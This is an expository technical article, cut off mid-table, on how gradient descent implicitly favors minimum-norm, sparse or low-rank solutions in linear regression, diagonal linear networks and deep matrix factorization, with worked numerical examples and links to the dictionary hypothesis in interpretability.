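# Implicit biases of gradient descent toward sparse and low-rank solutions

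## How gradient descent chooses among solutions

Almost all neural networks are trained with gradient descent. It starts from initial parameter values and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though the loss has no term for this tendency. Some authors call this implicit regularization, in contrast to explicit regularization, where the designer adds a penalty to the loss or shrinks the weights toward zero during training (weight decay).

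Theorists have proved that, in several simplified models, gradient descent leads to sparse solutions, in which most entries are zero, or to low-rank ones, in which a matrix acts along only a few independent directions. Researchers who study the internals of large language models make a similar-sounding assumption, that each internal state of the model combines a few meaningful directions from a very large set. Whether the theorems explain why internal states would have this structure depends on some definitions and one small calculation.

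### Many solutions with the same loss

An interpolating solution is a setting of the parameters that fits every training example exactly. Each example puts one condition on the parameters, so a model with more parameters than examples usually has many such solutions. For a linear model with d weights and n examples, where d is larger than n, the interpolating solutions are the weight vectors w that satisfy Xw = y. The rows of the matrix X are the inputs, and the vector y contains the targets. If the rows are linearly independent, at least one solution exists, and adding any vector z with Xz = 0 gives another, as *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) explains. The solutions form a flat space of dimension d − n. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) describes how nonlinear networks with enough parameters generically have curved surfaces of interpolating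 solutions.

These solutions can behave very differently on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, which has ten classes. Without weight decay or data augmentation, it reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images and 85.75 percent on test images. When they trained the same network on random labels, it again reached 100 percent on the training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78 percent, about chance for ten classes. A network that can fit arbitrary labels could presumably also fit the correct labels on the training images while misclassifying other images. So the perfect fit does not explain the 85.75 percent test accuracy, and something else must have ruled out the solutions that do badly on new images.

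Two years earlier, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) had suggested in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* that the optimization itself does this. They trained networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, without explicit regularization. Thirty-two hidden units were enough for zero training error, but the test error kept falling as they added more. They guessed that gradient descent ends at solutions of low complexity, perhaps of small norm, and that larger networks contain simpler solutions. They did not know the right measure of complexity.

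Most later theoretical work has tried to find that measure. For regression, Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, describes the aim as finding a function R of the parameters such that, whenever training converges to zero loss, it reaches a solution with the smallest R among all zero-loss solutions. Most proofs use gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, because a smooth path is easier to analyze than a sequence of jumps. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, note that rigorous results mostly cover shallow or linear networks and idealized algorithms, and that any extension to the networks used in practice needs an empirical check.

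### Linear regression from a zero start

In plain linear regression the answer is known, and the proof takes a few lines. The loss is half the sum of squared errors, ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Its gradient is

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

a weighted sum of the inputs, with the current errors as weights. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this from w. If w starts at zero, then after one step it is a weighted sum of the inputs, after two steps it is still one, and so on. The weights never leave the span of the inputs, which has at most n dimensions however large d may be.

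Suppose the process converges to an interpolating solution w\*. It lies in the span, so it has the form Xᵀα for some vector α. Any other solution is w\* + z with Xz = 0, and Xz = 0 means precisely that z is at right angles to every input, hence to w\* as well. By Pythagoras,

‖w\* + z‖² = ‖w\*‖² + ‖z‖²,

which is larger than ‖w\*‖² unless z is zero. So gradient descent from zero reaches the solution with the smallest L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length. When the inputs are independent the solution has the closed form Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

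The smallest example has two weights and one data point, x = (1, 2) with target y = 2. The solutions are the pairs with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, which form a line in the plane. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so weights that start at (0, 0) move along the ray from there through (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, they go to (0.2, 0.4), then (0.3, 0.6), then (0.35, 0.7), and converge to (0.4, 0.8), where the ray meets the line. The L2 norm there is about 0.89, the smallest on the line.

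The point (0, 1) also fits the data exactly, and it is sparse. Gradient descent from zero does not converge to it because its L2 norm is 1, larger than the 0.89 of (0.4, 0.8). But (0, 1) has the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, at 1 compared with 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8). A unit of weight adds the same amount to the L1 norm on either coordinate but produces twice the output on the second, so minimizing the L1 norm puts all the weight there. The L2 norm grows with the square of each entry, so minimizing it favors spreading the weight over both coordinates. In general, minimizing the L1 norm tends to produce zeros, while minimizing the L2 norm tends not to.

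| Solution | Output on x = (1, 2) | L1 norm | L2 norm | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Rotating the coordinate axes changes the L1 norm of a vector but not its L2 norm, and this difference will matter for neural networks. Because the L2 norm stays the same, the bias of plain linear regression doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Whether a vector is sparse does depend on that choice, so anyone claiming that training produces sparsity has to specify the axes along which the zeros appear.

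*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the L2 result still holds when training examples are sampled randomly, and when the usual forms of momentum are used from a zero start, provided that the process converges to a solution. In general, gradient descent reaches the solution closest to where it started, so in the example, starting from (1, 0) leads to (1.2, 0.4).

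Changing the algorithm can change the solution. Coordinate descent, for instance, updates only the weight with the largest gradient. In the example, the second entry of the gradient is always twice the first, so coordinate descent from zero moves only the second weight and ends at (0, 1), the sparse solution. This solution also has the smallest L1 norm, but that match is specific to this example. Coordinate descent is steepest descent measured in the L1 norm, and Gunasekar and colleagues found that steepest descent in a general norm need not reach the solution with the smallest norm. They also found that even the step size affects which solution natural gradient descent, another variant, reaches.

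Gradient descent on plain linear regression has no bias toward sparse solutions, but reparameterizing the same linear function can introduce one. If each weight is a product of trainable parameters, as in a diagonal linear network, gradient flow from infinitesimally small initial values minimizes the L1 norm, which favors sparse solutions. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks under Infinitesimal Initialization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to a wider class of such networks.

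The result is slightly different for classification losses, which include the loss used to train language models. The logistic loss is positive for every finite set of weights and approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the weights never settle at a final solution, though their direction can converge. Vardi reports that, for data a linear classifier can separate, the limiting direction is the one with the largest margin, the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples, again measured in the L2 norm. The distance from this direction generally shrinks only like 1/log T after T steps, so a finite training run may stop well short of it.

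A small norm does not guarantee good predictions. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm solution for a kernel method, a type of linear method, on images of handwritten digits. The solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 percent. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6 percent. An implicit bias describes which solution training reaches, but whether that solution predicts well depends on the data.

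### Singular values and the measures of rank

Low rank is the matrix counterpart of sparsity. Any matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and may also rotate or reflect the result. The stretch factors are its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Because this sum is the L1 norm of the singular values, minimizing it favors low rank for the same reason that minimizing the L1 norm of a vector favors zeros. The nuclear norm is also convex, unlike the rank, and Neyshabur and colleagues explain that this makes it far easier to minimize.

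Rank is a poor measure for trained networks because a tiny amount of noise turns zero singular values into small nonzero ones, which raises the rank to its maximum. Two graded measures are common substitutes. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a real-valued extension of rank. It is the exponential of the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared singular values) divided by the square of the largest singular value. According to *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015), the stable rank lies between 1 and the rank and varies continuously with the matrix.

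A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13. The entropy of these proportions is about 0.79, so the effective rank is about 2.2. The stable rank is 103/100, or 1.03. By comparison, a matrix whose only nonzero singular values are 1 and 1 has a rank, effective rank and stable rank of 2.

| Measure | Formula | Singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 | Singular values 1, 1 |
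|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of nonzero σᵢ | 4 | 2 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 2.2 | 2 |
| Stable rank | Σ σᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.03 | 2 |
| Nuclear norm | Σ σᵢ | 13 | 2 |

The measures disagree about which matrix is closer to low rank. The second has the lower rank and effective rank, but the first has the lower stable rank. The nuclear norm is not really a count, since doubling a matrix doubles its nuclear norm. A claim that a network's weights are "low rank" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

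The stable rank needs care because one large singular value can outweigh all the others. In the example, subtracting 9 from the first singular value is a rank-one change that makes all four singular values equal to 1, and it raises the stable rank from 1.03 to 4. A rank-one change can never raise the ordinary rank by more than one. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes that the stable rank satisfies none of the fundamental properties of rank, even though it resists small perturbations.

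### The dictionary hypothesis

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activation vector. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activation vectors. The dictionary hypothesis is that

h ≈ Wf,

where h is the activation vector, with m entries, W is the dictionary, a matrix whose d columns are the feature directions, and f is the code, a list of d feature values of which only a few are nonzero on any one input. The dictionary W stays the same for all inputs and the code f changes with each. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, use this formula, with a residual for whatever the features leave out.

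Usually d is larger than m. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal. Because the directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up some of any overlapping feature active on the same input. Sparse codes keep this interference manageable.

With d larger than m, recovering the code from the activation vector is the same kind of problem as linear regression with too few examples. As in the two-weight example, suppose the activation is the single number 2 and the dictionary holds two features that contribute 1 and 2 per unit. The code (0.4, 0.8) reproduces the activation with both features on, and (0, 1) reproduces it with one. The activation alone doesn't determine which code to choose. Researchers resolve this by requiring few active entries when they fit sparse autoencoders, networks that find a dictionary from a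 model's activations. Because researchers impose this requirement, a sparse description found this way is not yet evidence that training favored sparse combinations.

The hypothesis also needs a limit on the size of the dictionary. If the dictionary had one column for every recorded activation vector, each code would need only one nonzero entry, and the formula would hold for any network. The hypothesis is informative only if a dictionary much smaller than the data gives accurate reconstructions with few active features, including on new inputs.

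A principled argument for the hypothesis that large models represent their inputs as sparse combinations of dictionary features would derive these representations from the way networks learn. The obvious place to look is the theorems on gradient descent's implicit bias toward sparse or low-rank solutions. But these theorems mostly describe weights, which are fixed once training ends, while the hypothesis describes activations, which differ from one input to the next. Do the theorems give any reason to expect sparse activations?

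## Diagonal linear networks and the L1 norm

How strongly a diagonal linear network favors sparse solutions depends on the size of its initial weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the bias for a network with output β·x and coefficients

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

A single square cannot be negative, so the model writes each coefficient as the difference of two squares. All the weights start at the same value α > 0, so every coefficient starts at zero. If the weights started at zero, every gradient would be zero and the weights would never change.

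The name comes from an equivalent form, a two-layer network with diagonal weight matrices. Each input coordinate has its own hidden unit, with incoming weight aᵢ and outgoing weight bᵢ, so its coefficient is aᵢbᵢ. Setting aᵢ = uᵢ + vᵢ and bᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ turns one form into the other, and gradient flow follows the same path in both, but at different speeds.

### From gradient flow to a penalty

Let r = Xβ − y be the vector of current errors, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. Gradient flow then changes the weights at the rates

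duᵢ/dt = −2uᵢ(Xᵀr)ᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2vᵢ(Xᵀr)ᵢ.

Each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size, like money at compound interest, so the solutions are exponentials. If ν stands for −4 times the integral of r over the training so far, then uᵢ² = α² exp((Xᵀν)ᵢ) and vᵢ² = α² exp(−(Xᵀν)ᵢ). Subtracting gives

β = 2α² sinh(Xᵀν),

where sinh z = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2 acts on each entry separately.

Gradient descent on plain linear regression, started from zero, gives weights of the form Xᵀν, and the diagonal network applies sinh to each entry of such a vector. The two models behave alike when the entries are small, because sinh z is close to z for small z. For large z, sinh z grows exponentially, so an entry of Xᵀν that is modestly larger than the others produces a much larger coefficient.

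To find out what the limit of gradient flow minimizes, Woodworth and colleagues worked backward. Suppose the limit fits the data, and suppose it also minimizes some convex penalty Q among all solutions of Xβ = y. At such a minimum, the gradient of Q must be a weighted sum of the inputs, Xᵀν for some ν. Otherwise a move that left the outputs on the training data unchanged could still lower Q. Inverting the formula for β gives Xᵀν = arcsinh(β/2α²), so the penalty must have this slope in each coordinate. Integrating the slope gives

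Q(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

So whenever gradient flow reaches an interpolating solution, it is the one with the smallest Q. The argument assumes that training reaches zero loss, but it doesn't require the value of ν, which would be very hard to calculate.

The slope of Q shows whether the penalty is closer to the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm. The squared L2 norm has a slope proportional to the coefficient, while the L1 norm has the same slope at every positive coefficient. With α = 1, the slope of Q rises from 0.05 at a coefficient of 0.1 to 0.48 at a coefficient of 1, close to the tenfold increase of the squared L2 norm. With α = 0.01, the slopes at those coefficients are 6.9 and 9.2, much closer to the constant slope of the L1 norm. As α goes to zero, Q divided by log(1/α²) tends to the L1 norm, and as α goes to infinity, Q becomes proportional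 to the squared L2 norm.

Distance in weight space doesn't fully explain the bias. In plain linear regression, gradient descent picks the solution whose weights lie nearest to their starting values. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the penalty that this rule would imply for the weights u and v. It has the same two limits as the actual penalty, but it approaches the L1 norm at a far larger α.

The zeros in β correspond to individual input coordinates because the diagonal layers act on each coordinate separately. If a coordinate's entry in β is zero, that coordinate never affects the network's output.

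### How small the initial weights must be

In the earlier example, with the single data point x = (1, 2) and target 2, the coefficients are 2α² sinh ν and 2α² sinh 2ν, where ν is a single number fixed by the requirement β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. The result is close to the L2 solution (0.4, 0.8) when the starting weights are large and close to the sparse solution (0, 1) when they are small. The first two columns of results below come from this formula, for the original data point and for x = (1, 1.1) with target 1.1. The last column uses three factors per coefficient, βᵢ = uᵢ³ − vᵢ³. In every column the solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 1).

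| Starting weight α | Two factors, x = (1, 2) | Two factors, x = (1, 1.1) | Three factors, x = (1, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.39, 0.80) | (0.50, 0.55) | (0.50, 0.55) |
| 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) | (0.42, 0.62) | (0.15, 0.86) |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 1.00) | (0.32, 0.71) | (0.001, 0.999) |

With two factors and x = (1, 2), the unwanted first coefficient is roughly equal to the starting weight α, so a moderately small α is enough. With x = (1, 1.1), the two coordinates are almost equally useful, and α = 0.01 still leaves a first coefficient of 0.32. Reducing that coefficient to 0.01 would take an α of about 10⁻¹¹.

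The general bounds are just as demanding. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the L1 norm of the result comes within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum once α is small enough, but their condition includes the requirement

α ≤ exp(−d/(ε‖β\*‖₁)),

where d is the number of coefficients and ‖β\*‖₁ is the smallest possible L1 norm. For 100 coefficients, a minimum norm of 10 and a tolerance of 10 percent, this is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The condition is sufficient, and many problems need much less, as the first column of the table shows. Woodworth and colleagues also proved, however, that Q cannot match the L1 norm on all vectors at once unless α is exponentially small in 1/ε. The L2 end is much easier to reach, since a polynomially large α suffices.

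For any number of factors D, with βᵢ = uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ, the limit for small α is still the solution with the smallest L1 norm, but when D ≥ 3, α only has to be polynomially small. Part of the improvement in the table comes from the smaller starting scale, since 0.01³ is less than 0.01². But even when both models start at the same scale, αᴰ = 10⁻⁴, the first coefficient ends at 0.32 with two factors and 0.04 with three.

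Whether the L1 bias improves predictions depends on whether the true coefficients are sparse. If only k of the d coefficients are nonzero, the solution with the smallest L1 norm predicts well from a number of examples proportional to k log d, while the one with the smallest L2 norm needs a number proportional to d. A smaller α then helps, but it also slows training because the weights start closer to zero. The all-zero point is a saddle, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is not at a minimum, and training takes longer to move away from it when it starts nearby.

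Researchers call training from weights near zero the small-initialization or rich regime. In the kernel regime, at the other extreme, the weights start so large that they barely move in relative terms, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Woodworth and colleagues looked for the same transition in ordinary nonlinear networks by multiplying standard initial weights by α. A network with 5,000 hidden units fitted every training image of handwritten digits at each scale they tried. Its test error was about 1.4 percent for α up to 2 and about 2.4 percent for α of 50 or more. Standard initialization, α = 1, was just outside the kernel regime. These experiments show that the starting scale matters in nonlinear networks too, but they measured test error and how far the features moved, which provide little evidence about sparsity.

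According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), making a diagonal network k times as wide has the same effect as multiplying its starting scale α by √k, so a wide network needs smaller initial weights to stay in the rich regime. With classification losses, however, training for long enough leads to the rich bias from any starting scale.

### The order in which coefficients grow

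The compound growth of the weights also determines when each coefficient becomes large. Suppose the data are two points, (1, 0) with target 4 and (0, 1) with target 1, so that the two coefficients evolve separately. While βᵢ is still tiny, uᵢ grows like α exp(2cᵢt), where cᵢ is the correlation of input coordinate i with the current errors. Here c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 1. The weight reaches an appreciable size at time log(1/α)/(2cᵢ), which in units of ½ log(1/α) is 1/4 for the first coefficient and 1 for the second.

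In these units, the share of time taken by the rise goes to zero as α does. In the limit, β₁ jumps from 0 to 4 at time 1/4, and β₂ jumps from 0 to 1 at time 1. Between the jumps, the coefficients stay close to (4, 0), which is another saddle. The second pair of weights is near zero there, so its gradient is also near zero, although the loss could still fall. Zhao and colleagues credit Pesme and Flammarion (2023) with proving that two-layer diagonal networks in general move from saddle to saddle in this way until they reach the solution with the smallest L1 norm.

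The same calculation explains the small leftover coefficients in the table. For x = (1, 2) with target 2, the starting correlations are 2 and 4. By the time u₂ has grown from α to about 1, u₁ has grown only to about √α, which makes β₁ about α. The model then fits the data point, so the error vanishes and β₁ stops growing.

Zhao and colleagues describe the general case in terms of distance and speed. The speed of a coefficient is its correlation with the current errors. The distance it has to cover before it becomes appreciable depends only on the direction of its initial weights. For three layers with weights a, b and c, where c starts smallest in size, at c₀, the distance to a large positive value is

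D⁺ = ∫ dx / (√(x² + μ₁²) √(x² + μ₂²)), from c₀ to infinity.

Here μ₁² = a² − c² and μ₂² = b² − c², both of which stay constant under gradient flow. The waiting time is D⁺ divided by the speed and by the scale of the initial weights, so it grows like 1/α with three layers, compared with log(1/α) for two. The wait also ends more abruptly with three layers. If all three weights start at α, a coefficient with half the speed of the fastest one has factors of only about 2α when the fastest takes off, compared with √α for two layers. This is why the leftovers are much smaller with three layers.

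When the inputs overlap, each newly grown coefficient accounts for part of the errors and so changes the speed of the others. Zhao and colleagues proved that, for infinitesimal initial weights, training follows this procedure:

1. Every coefficient starts at zero with a running score of zero, and the scores accumulate the correlations with the current errors.
2. When the score of a zero coefficient reaches an upper threshold tᵢ⁺, the coefficient becomes positive. If the score reaches −tᵢ⁻ first, it becomes negative.
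3. All active coefficients move to the values with the smallest squared error, except that those already active cannot change sign. One that hits zero becomes inactive again.
4. The scores resume from their current values until the data are fitted.

This process differs from a greedy method that always adds the coordinate with the largest current correlation, because the scores accumulate past correlations and coefficients can return to zero. Matrix factorization with tiny initial weights does behave greedily, increasing the rank step by step.

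The result minimizes Σᵢ (tᵢ⁺βᵢ⁺ + tᵢ⁻βᵢ⁻) among all solutions, where βᵢ⁺ and βᵢ⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of βᵢ. In the standard two-layer network, all the thresholds are equal, and the sum is proportional to the ordinary L1 norm. With three or more layers, the thresholds are the distances, which depend on the initial weights unless these are all equal. A generic start therefore gives a weighted L1 norm that can also treat positive and negative values differently, so a random start can change which inputs the network uses. For x = (1, 2), the sum is t₂⁺ at the solution (0, 1) and 2t₁⁺ at (2, 0). If t₁⁺ is less than half of t₂⁺, training ends at (2, 0), which is just as sparse but uses the other coordinate.

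Depth and starting scale also affect how the thresholds spread the jumps over time. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) studied a model with positive coefficients that evolve independently. They called learning incremental if one coefficient nearly reaches its target before another has moved much. Suppose two targets differ by 10 percent, and the larger coefficient must reach 90 percent of its target before the smaller reaches 10 percent of its own. With two factors, their bounds require initial coefficients below about 10⁻¹⁰ of the smaller target. With three factors, the limit is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. Clean steps are therefore hard to see in practice with two factors unless the targets are far apart.

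The jumps also connect training time to the lasso, a standard statistical method that minimizes the squared error plus a multiple of the L1 norm. In the example with targets 4 and 1, β₁ is 0 until time 1/4 and 4 afterward, so its average up to a later time s is 4 − 1/s. The lasso gives exactly the same coefficient when it minimizes half the squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength 1/s. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2026) proves more generally that, for infinitesimal initial weights, the time average of β up to time s minimizes the lasso objective with penalty 1/s, provided that no coordinate of s times the lasso solution switches between increasing and decreasing as s grows.

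In 1,000 random problems with four coefficients and three examples, this condition held about 76 percent of the time. Where it fails, Berthier proved only an approximate match, though in the runs he plotted, the lasso objective was still within 4 percent of its minimum. Stopping early thus acts like a stronger penalty and gives a sparser average but a worse fit.

### Step size, noise and the optimizer

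Practical training takes finite steps on random batches of data. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extended the theory to cover finite steps and random batches for any number of layers. Under a bound on the step size, the coefficients converge to a limit that minimizes the same kind of penalty, which relates to a weighted L1 norm. However, the initialization in the formula changes by an amount that depends on the step sizes and the whole path of training, and that shrinks to zero as the steps do. Their error bound is linear in the step size, whereas an earlier analysis needed exponentially small steps. Even and colleagues (2023) had already studied how step size affects the solution.

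At each step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, proved that with the squared loss and small ρ, SAM reaches the solution that gradient flow would reach from smaller initial weights. To first order, SAM replaces the initialization scale α with α exp(−ρΔ), where Δ grows with the total loss accumulated over training, so slower training strengthens the L1 bias. Computing the first move separately for each example makes the effect about n times larger, where n is the number of examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare this with the finding of Pesme and colleagues (2021) that slower convergence also improves the bias of stochastic gradient descent.

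With the logistic loss, SAM can favor the smaller input coordinate. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, trained a two-layer diagonal network to classify the single data point (1, 2). Ordinary gradient descent converges to the direction (0, 1), which uses the larger coordinate. In a variant of SAM that perturbs every weight by the same amount ρ, a coefficient grows only if its weights start above ρ, and otherwise decays to zero. If only the first pair of weights starts above ρ, training converges to the direction (1, 0). The more common variant, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, converges to (0, 1) if the loss goes to zero, but it can rely on the smaller coordinate for much of training. Moon and colleagues conclude that a theorem about infinite training time may not describe how a network behaves when training stops.

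Random noise in the targets also biases stochastic gradient descent. After the loss is low, the noise keeps the weights moving slowly among solutions that fit about equally well, toward those where the loss curves less. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) compares this drift with that of Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Stochastic gradient descent minimizes the trace of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whereas Adam minimizes the sum of the square roots of H's diagonal entries.

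In a diagonal network whose input coordinates all have the same scale, the trace of H at a solution is proportional to Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²). For a given β, this sum is smallest when one weight in each pair is zero, and it then equals the L1 norm of β. Adam's quantity is proportional to Σᵢ (|uᵢ| + |vᵢ|), whose smallest value is Σᵢ √|βᵢ|. Splitting a coefficient of 1 into two coefficients of 0.5 leaves the L1 norm at 1 but raises the sum of square roots from 1 to 1.41, so Adam favors zeros more strongly. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, Adam recovered sparse coefficients from less data than stochastic gradient descent needed. This advantage disappeared in deep matrix factorization, where they think Adam's quantity doesn't favor low rank.

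### Weight decay on the factors

Weight decay also produces an L1 penalty in these networks, through a shorter argument. Suppose each coefficient is a product βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and training adds (λ/2) Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) to the loss. Since (|uᵢ| − |vᵢ|)² cannot be negative,

½(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) ≥ |uᵢvᵢ| = |βᵢ|,

with equality when the two factors have the same size. The cheapest way to produce a given coefficient therefore costs λ|βᵢ|. Minimizing the loss with weight decay on the factors is the same as minimizing the loss plus λ times the L1 norm of β, which is the lasso again. Ordinary weight decay on β itself would penalize the squared L2 norm and leave the coefficients spread out.

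Berthier notes that, under mild assumptions, gradient flow converges to the lasso solution. For x = (1, 2) with target 2 and λ = 0.1, that solution is (0, 0.975). The first coefficient is exactly zero even without tiny initial weights, but the output is 1.95 instead of 2. The sparsity here comes from explicit regularization rather than implicit bias.

Weight decay and implicit bias promote sparsity differently when each coefficient has more than two factors. Woodworth and colleagues point out that with D factors per coefficient, weight decay amounts to a penalty on Σᵢ |βᵢ|^(2/D). For three or more factors, this penalty is nonconvex and favors zeros more strongly than the L1 norm does. Under the squared loss, the implicit bias is still toward a small L1 norm, or a weighted version of it, at any depth.

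The identity also holds for matrices. If M = UVᵀ and the factors have enough columns to produce M, then

min ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) = ‖M‖\*,

where the minimum runs over all such factorizations, the norms on the left are Frobenius norms, and ‖M‖\* is the nuclear norm of M. To reach the minimum, write the singular value decomposition as M = PΣQᵀ and set U = PΣ^(1/2) and V = QΣ^(1/2). Each factor then has squared norm σ₁ + σ₂ + …, so half the sum of the two is the nuclear norm. No factorization can do better, because the nuclear norm is the trace of PᵀMQ = (PᵀU)(QᵀV)ᵀ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this trace is at most ‖U‖‖V‖, which is at most ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²).

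So weight decay on two matrices that a network multiplies together is a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, and it favors low rank. Berthier points out that without weight decay, gradient descent started from tiny factors does not in general find the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, although the theorem on diagonal networks suggests that it would.

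## Deep matrix factorization and low rank

Gradient descent on a product of matrices often ends at a low-rank solution even without weight decay. The usual test problem is matrix completion, the recovery of a whole matrix from some of its entries. A typical example is a table of film ratings with a row for each user, a column for each film and most cells empty. A low-rank matrix has far fewer degrees of freedom than entries, so a modest share of the entries can determine the rest.

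The loss ℓ(W) is half the sum of squared errors on the observed entries, so the missing entries do not affect it. If gradient descent trains the entries of W directly from zero, every missing entry has a zero gradient and stays at zero. A matrix factorization instead writes

W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁

and trains the N factors, which makes it a linear network with N layers. Each entry of W now depends on a row of one factor and a column of another, so fitting the observed entries also changes the missing ones. Theorists make the factors large enough for the product to equal any matrix, so that any preference for low rank must come from training.

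### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied symmetric products X = UUᵀ, which are positive semidefinite, meaning they have no negative eigenvalues. The data are measurements yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩, where Aᵢ is a known symmetric matrix and ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. In matrix completion, each Aᵢ picks out one entry of X.

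Their conjecture concerns gradient flow that starts at α times a full-rank matrix and runs to convergence. If the final matrix has a limit as α goes to zero, and this limit fits the data, they conjecture that the limit has the minimum nuclear norm among all positive semidefinite matrices that fit the data.

They proved this for measurement matrices that commute (AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ) and an initialization of α times the identity. Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of eigenvectors. In that basis, X stays diagonal throughout training, and each eigenvalue evolves like a coefficient uᵢ² in a diagonal linear network. Since the eigenvalues cannot be negative, their sum is both their L1 norm and the nuclear norm of X. The theorem is therefore the L1 result for diagonal networks in a rotated basis. Matrix completion seldom meets the commutativity condition, which fails whenever two observed entries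 lie in the same row.

For the general case the evidence was numerical. Gunasekar and colleagues went through all 15 patterns of four observed entries in a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix, with 10,000 sets of values for each. From small initial weights, most of the solvable problems ended close to the smallest possible nuclear norm. On a table of about 100,000 film ratings the match was looser:

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
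|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on two factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

The factorization predicted better even though its nuclear norm was slightly larger than necessary. This run could not refute the conjecture, which is about the limit as the initial weights and step sizes approach zero, because it used finite values for both. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged similar gaps in other experiments and thought that numerical error or a flaw in the conjecture could explain them.

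### How fast each singular value grows

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, looked at the path of training instead of its end point. The calculation is easiest when W is a single positive number σ and all N factors have the same value a, so that σ = aᴺ. The gradient for one factor contains the product of the others, so gradient flow changes each factor at the rate −aᴺ⁻¹ℓ′(σ). The product changes Naᴺ⁻¹ times as fast, which gives

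dσ/dt = −N a²ᴺ⁻² ℓ′(σ) = −N σ^(2−2/N) ℓ′(σ).

Arora and colleagues proved the same equation for every singular value of a matrix product:

dσᵣ/dt = N σᵣ^(2−2/N) gᵣ, with gᵣ = −uᵣᵀ ∇ℓ(W) vᵣ.

Here uᵣ and vᵣ are the singular vectors for σᵣ, and gᵣ measures how much the loss would fall if W grew along them. The proof assumes that neighboring factors start balanced, meaning W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ. All factors then have the same nonzero singular values in matching directions, so each contributes σᵣ^(1/N) to the product. Small random weights approximately satisfy this condition.

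With one layer, the exponent is zero, so the size of a singular value does not affect how fast it grows. With more layers, large singular values grow faster than small ones. Suppose two singular values both start at 0.001, their directions stay fixed, and g is always twice as large for the first as for the second. The table shows the size of the second when the first reaches 1.

| Layers N | Growth rate at equal g | Second singular value |
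|---|---|---|
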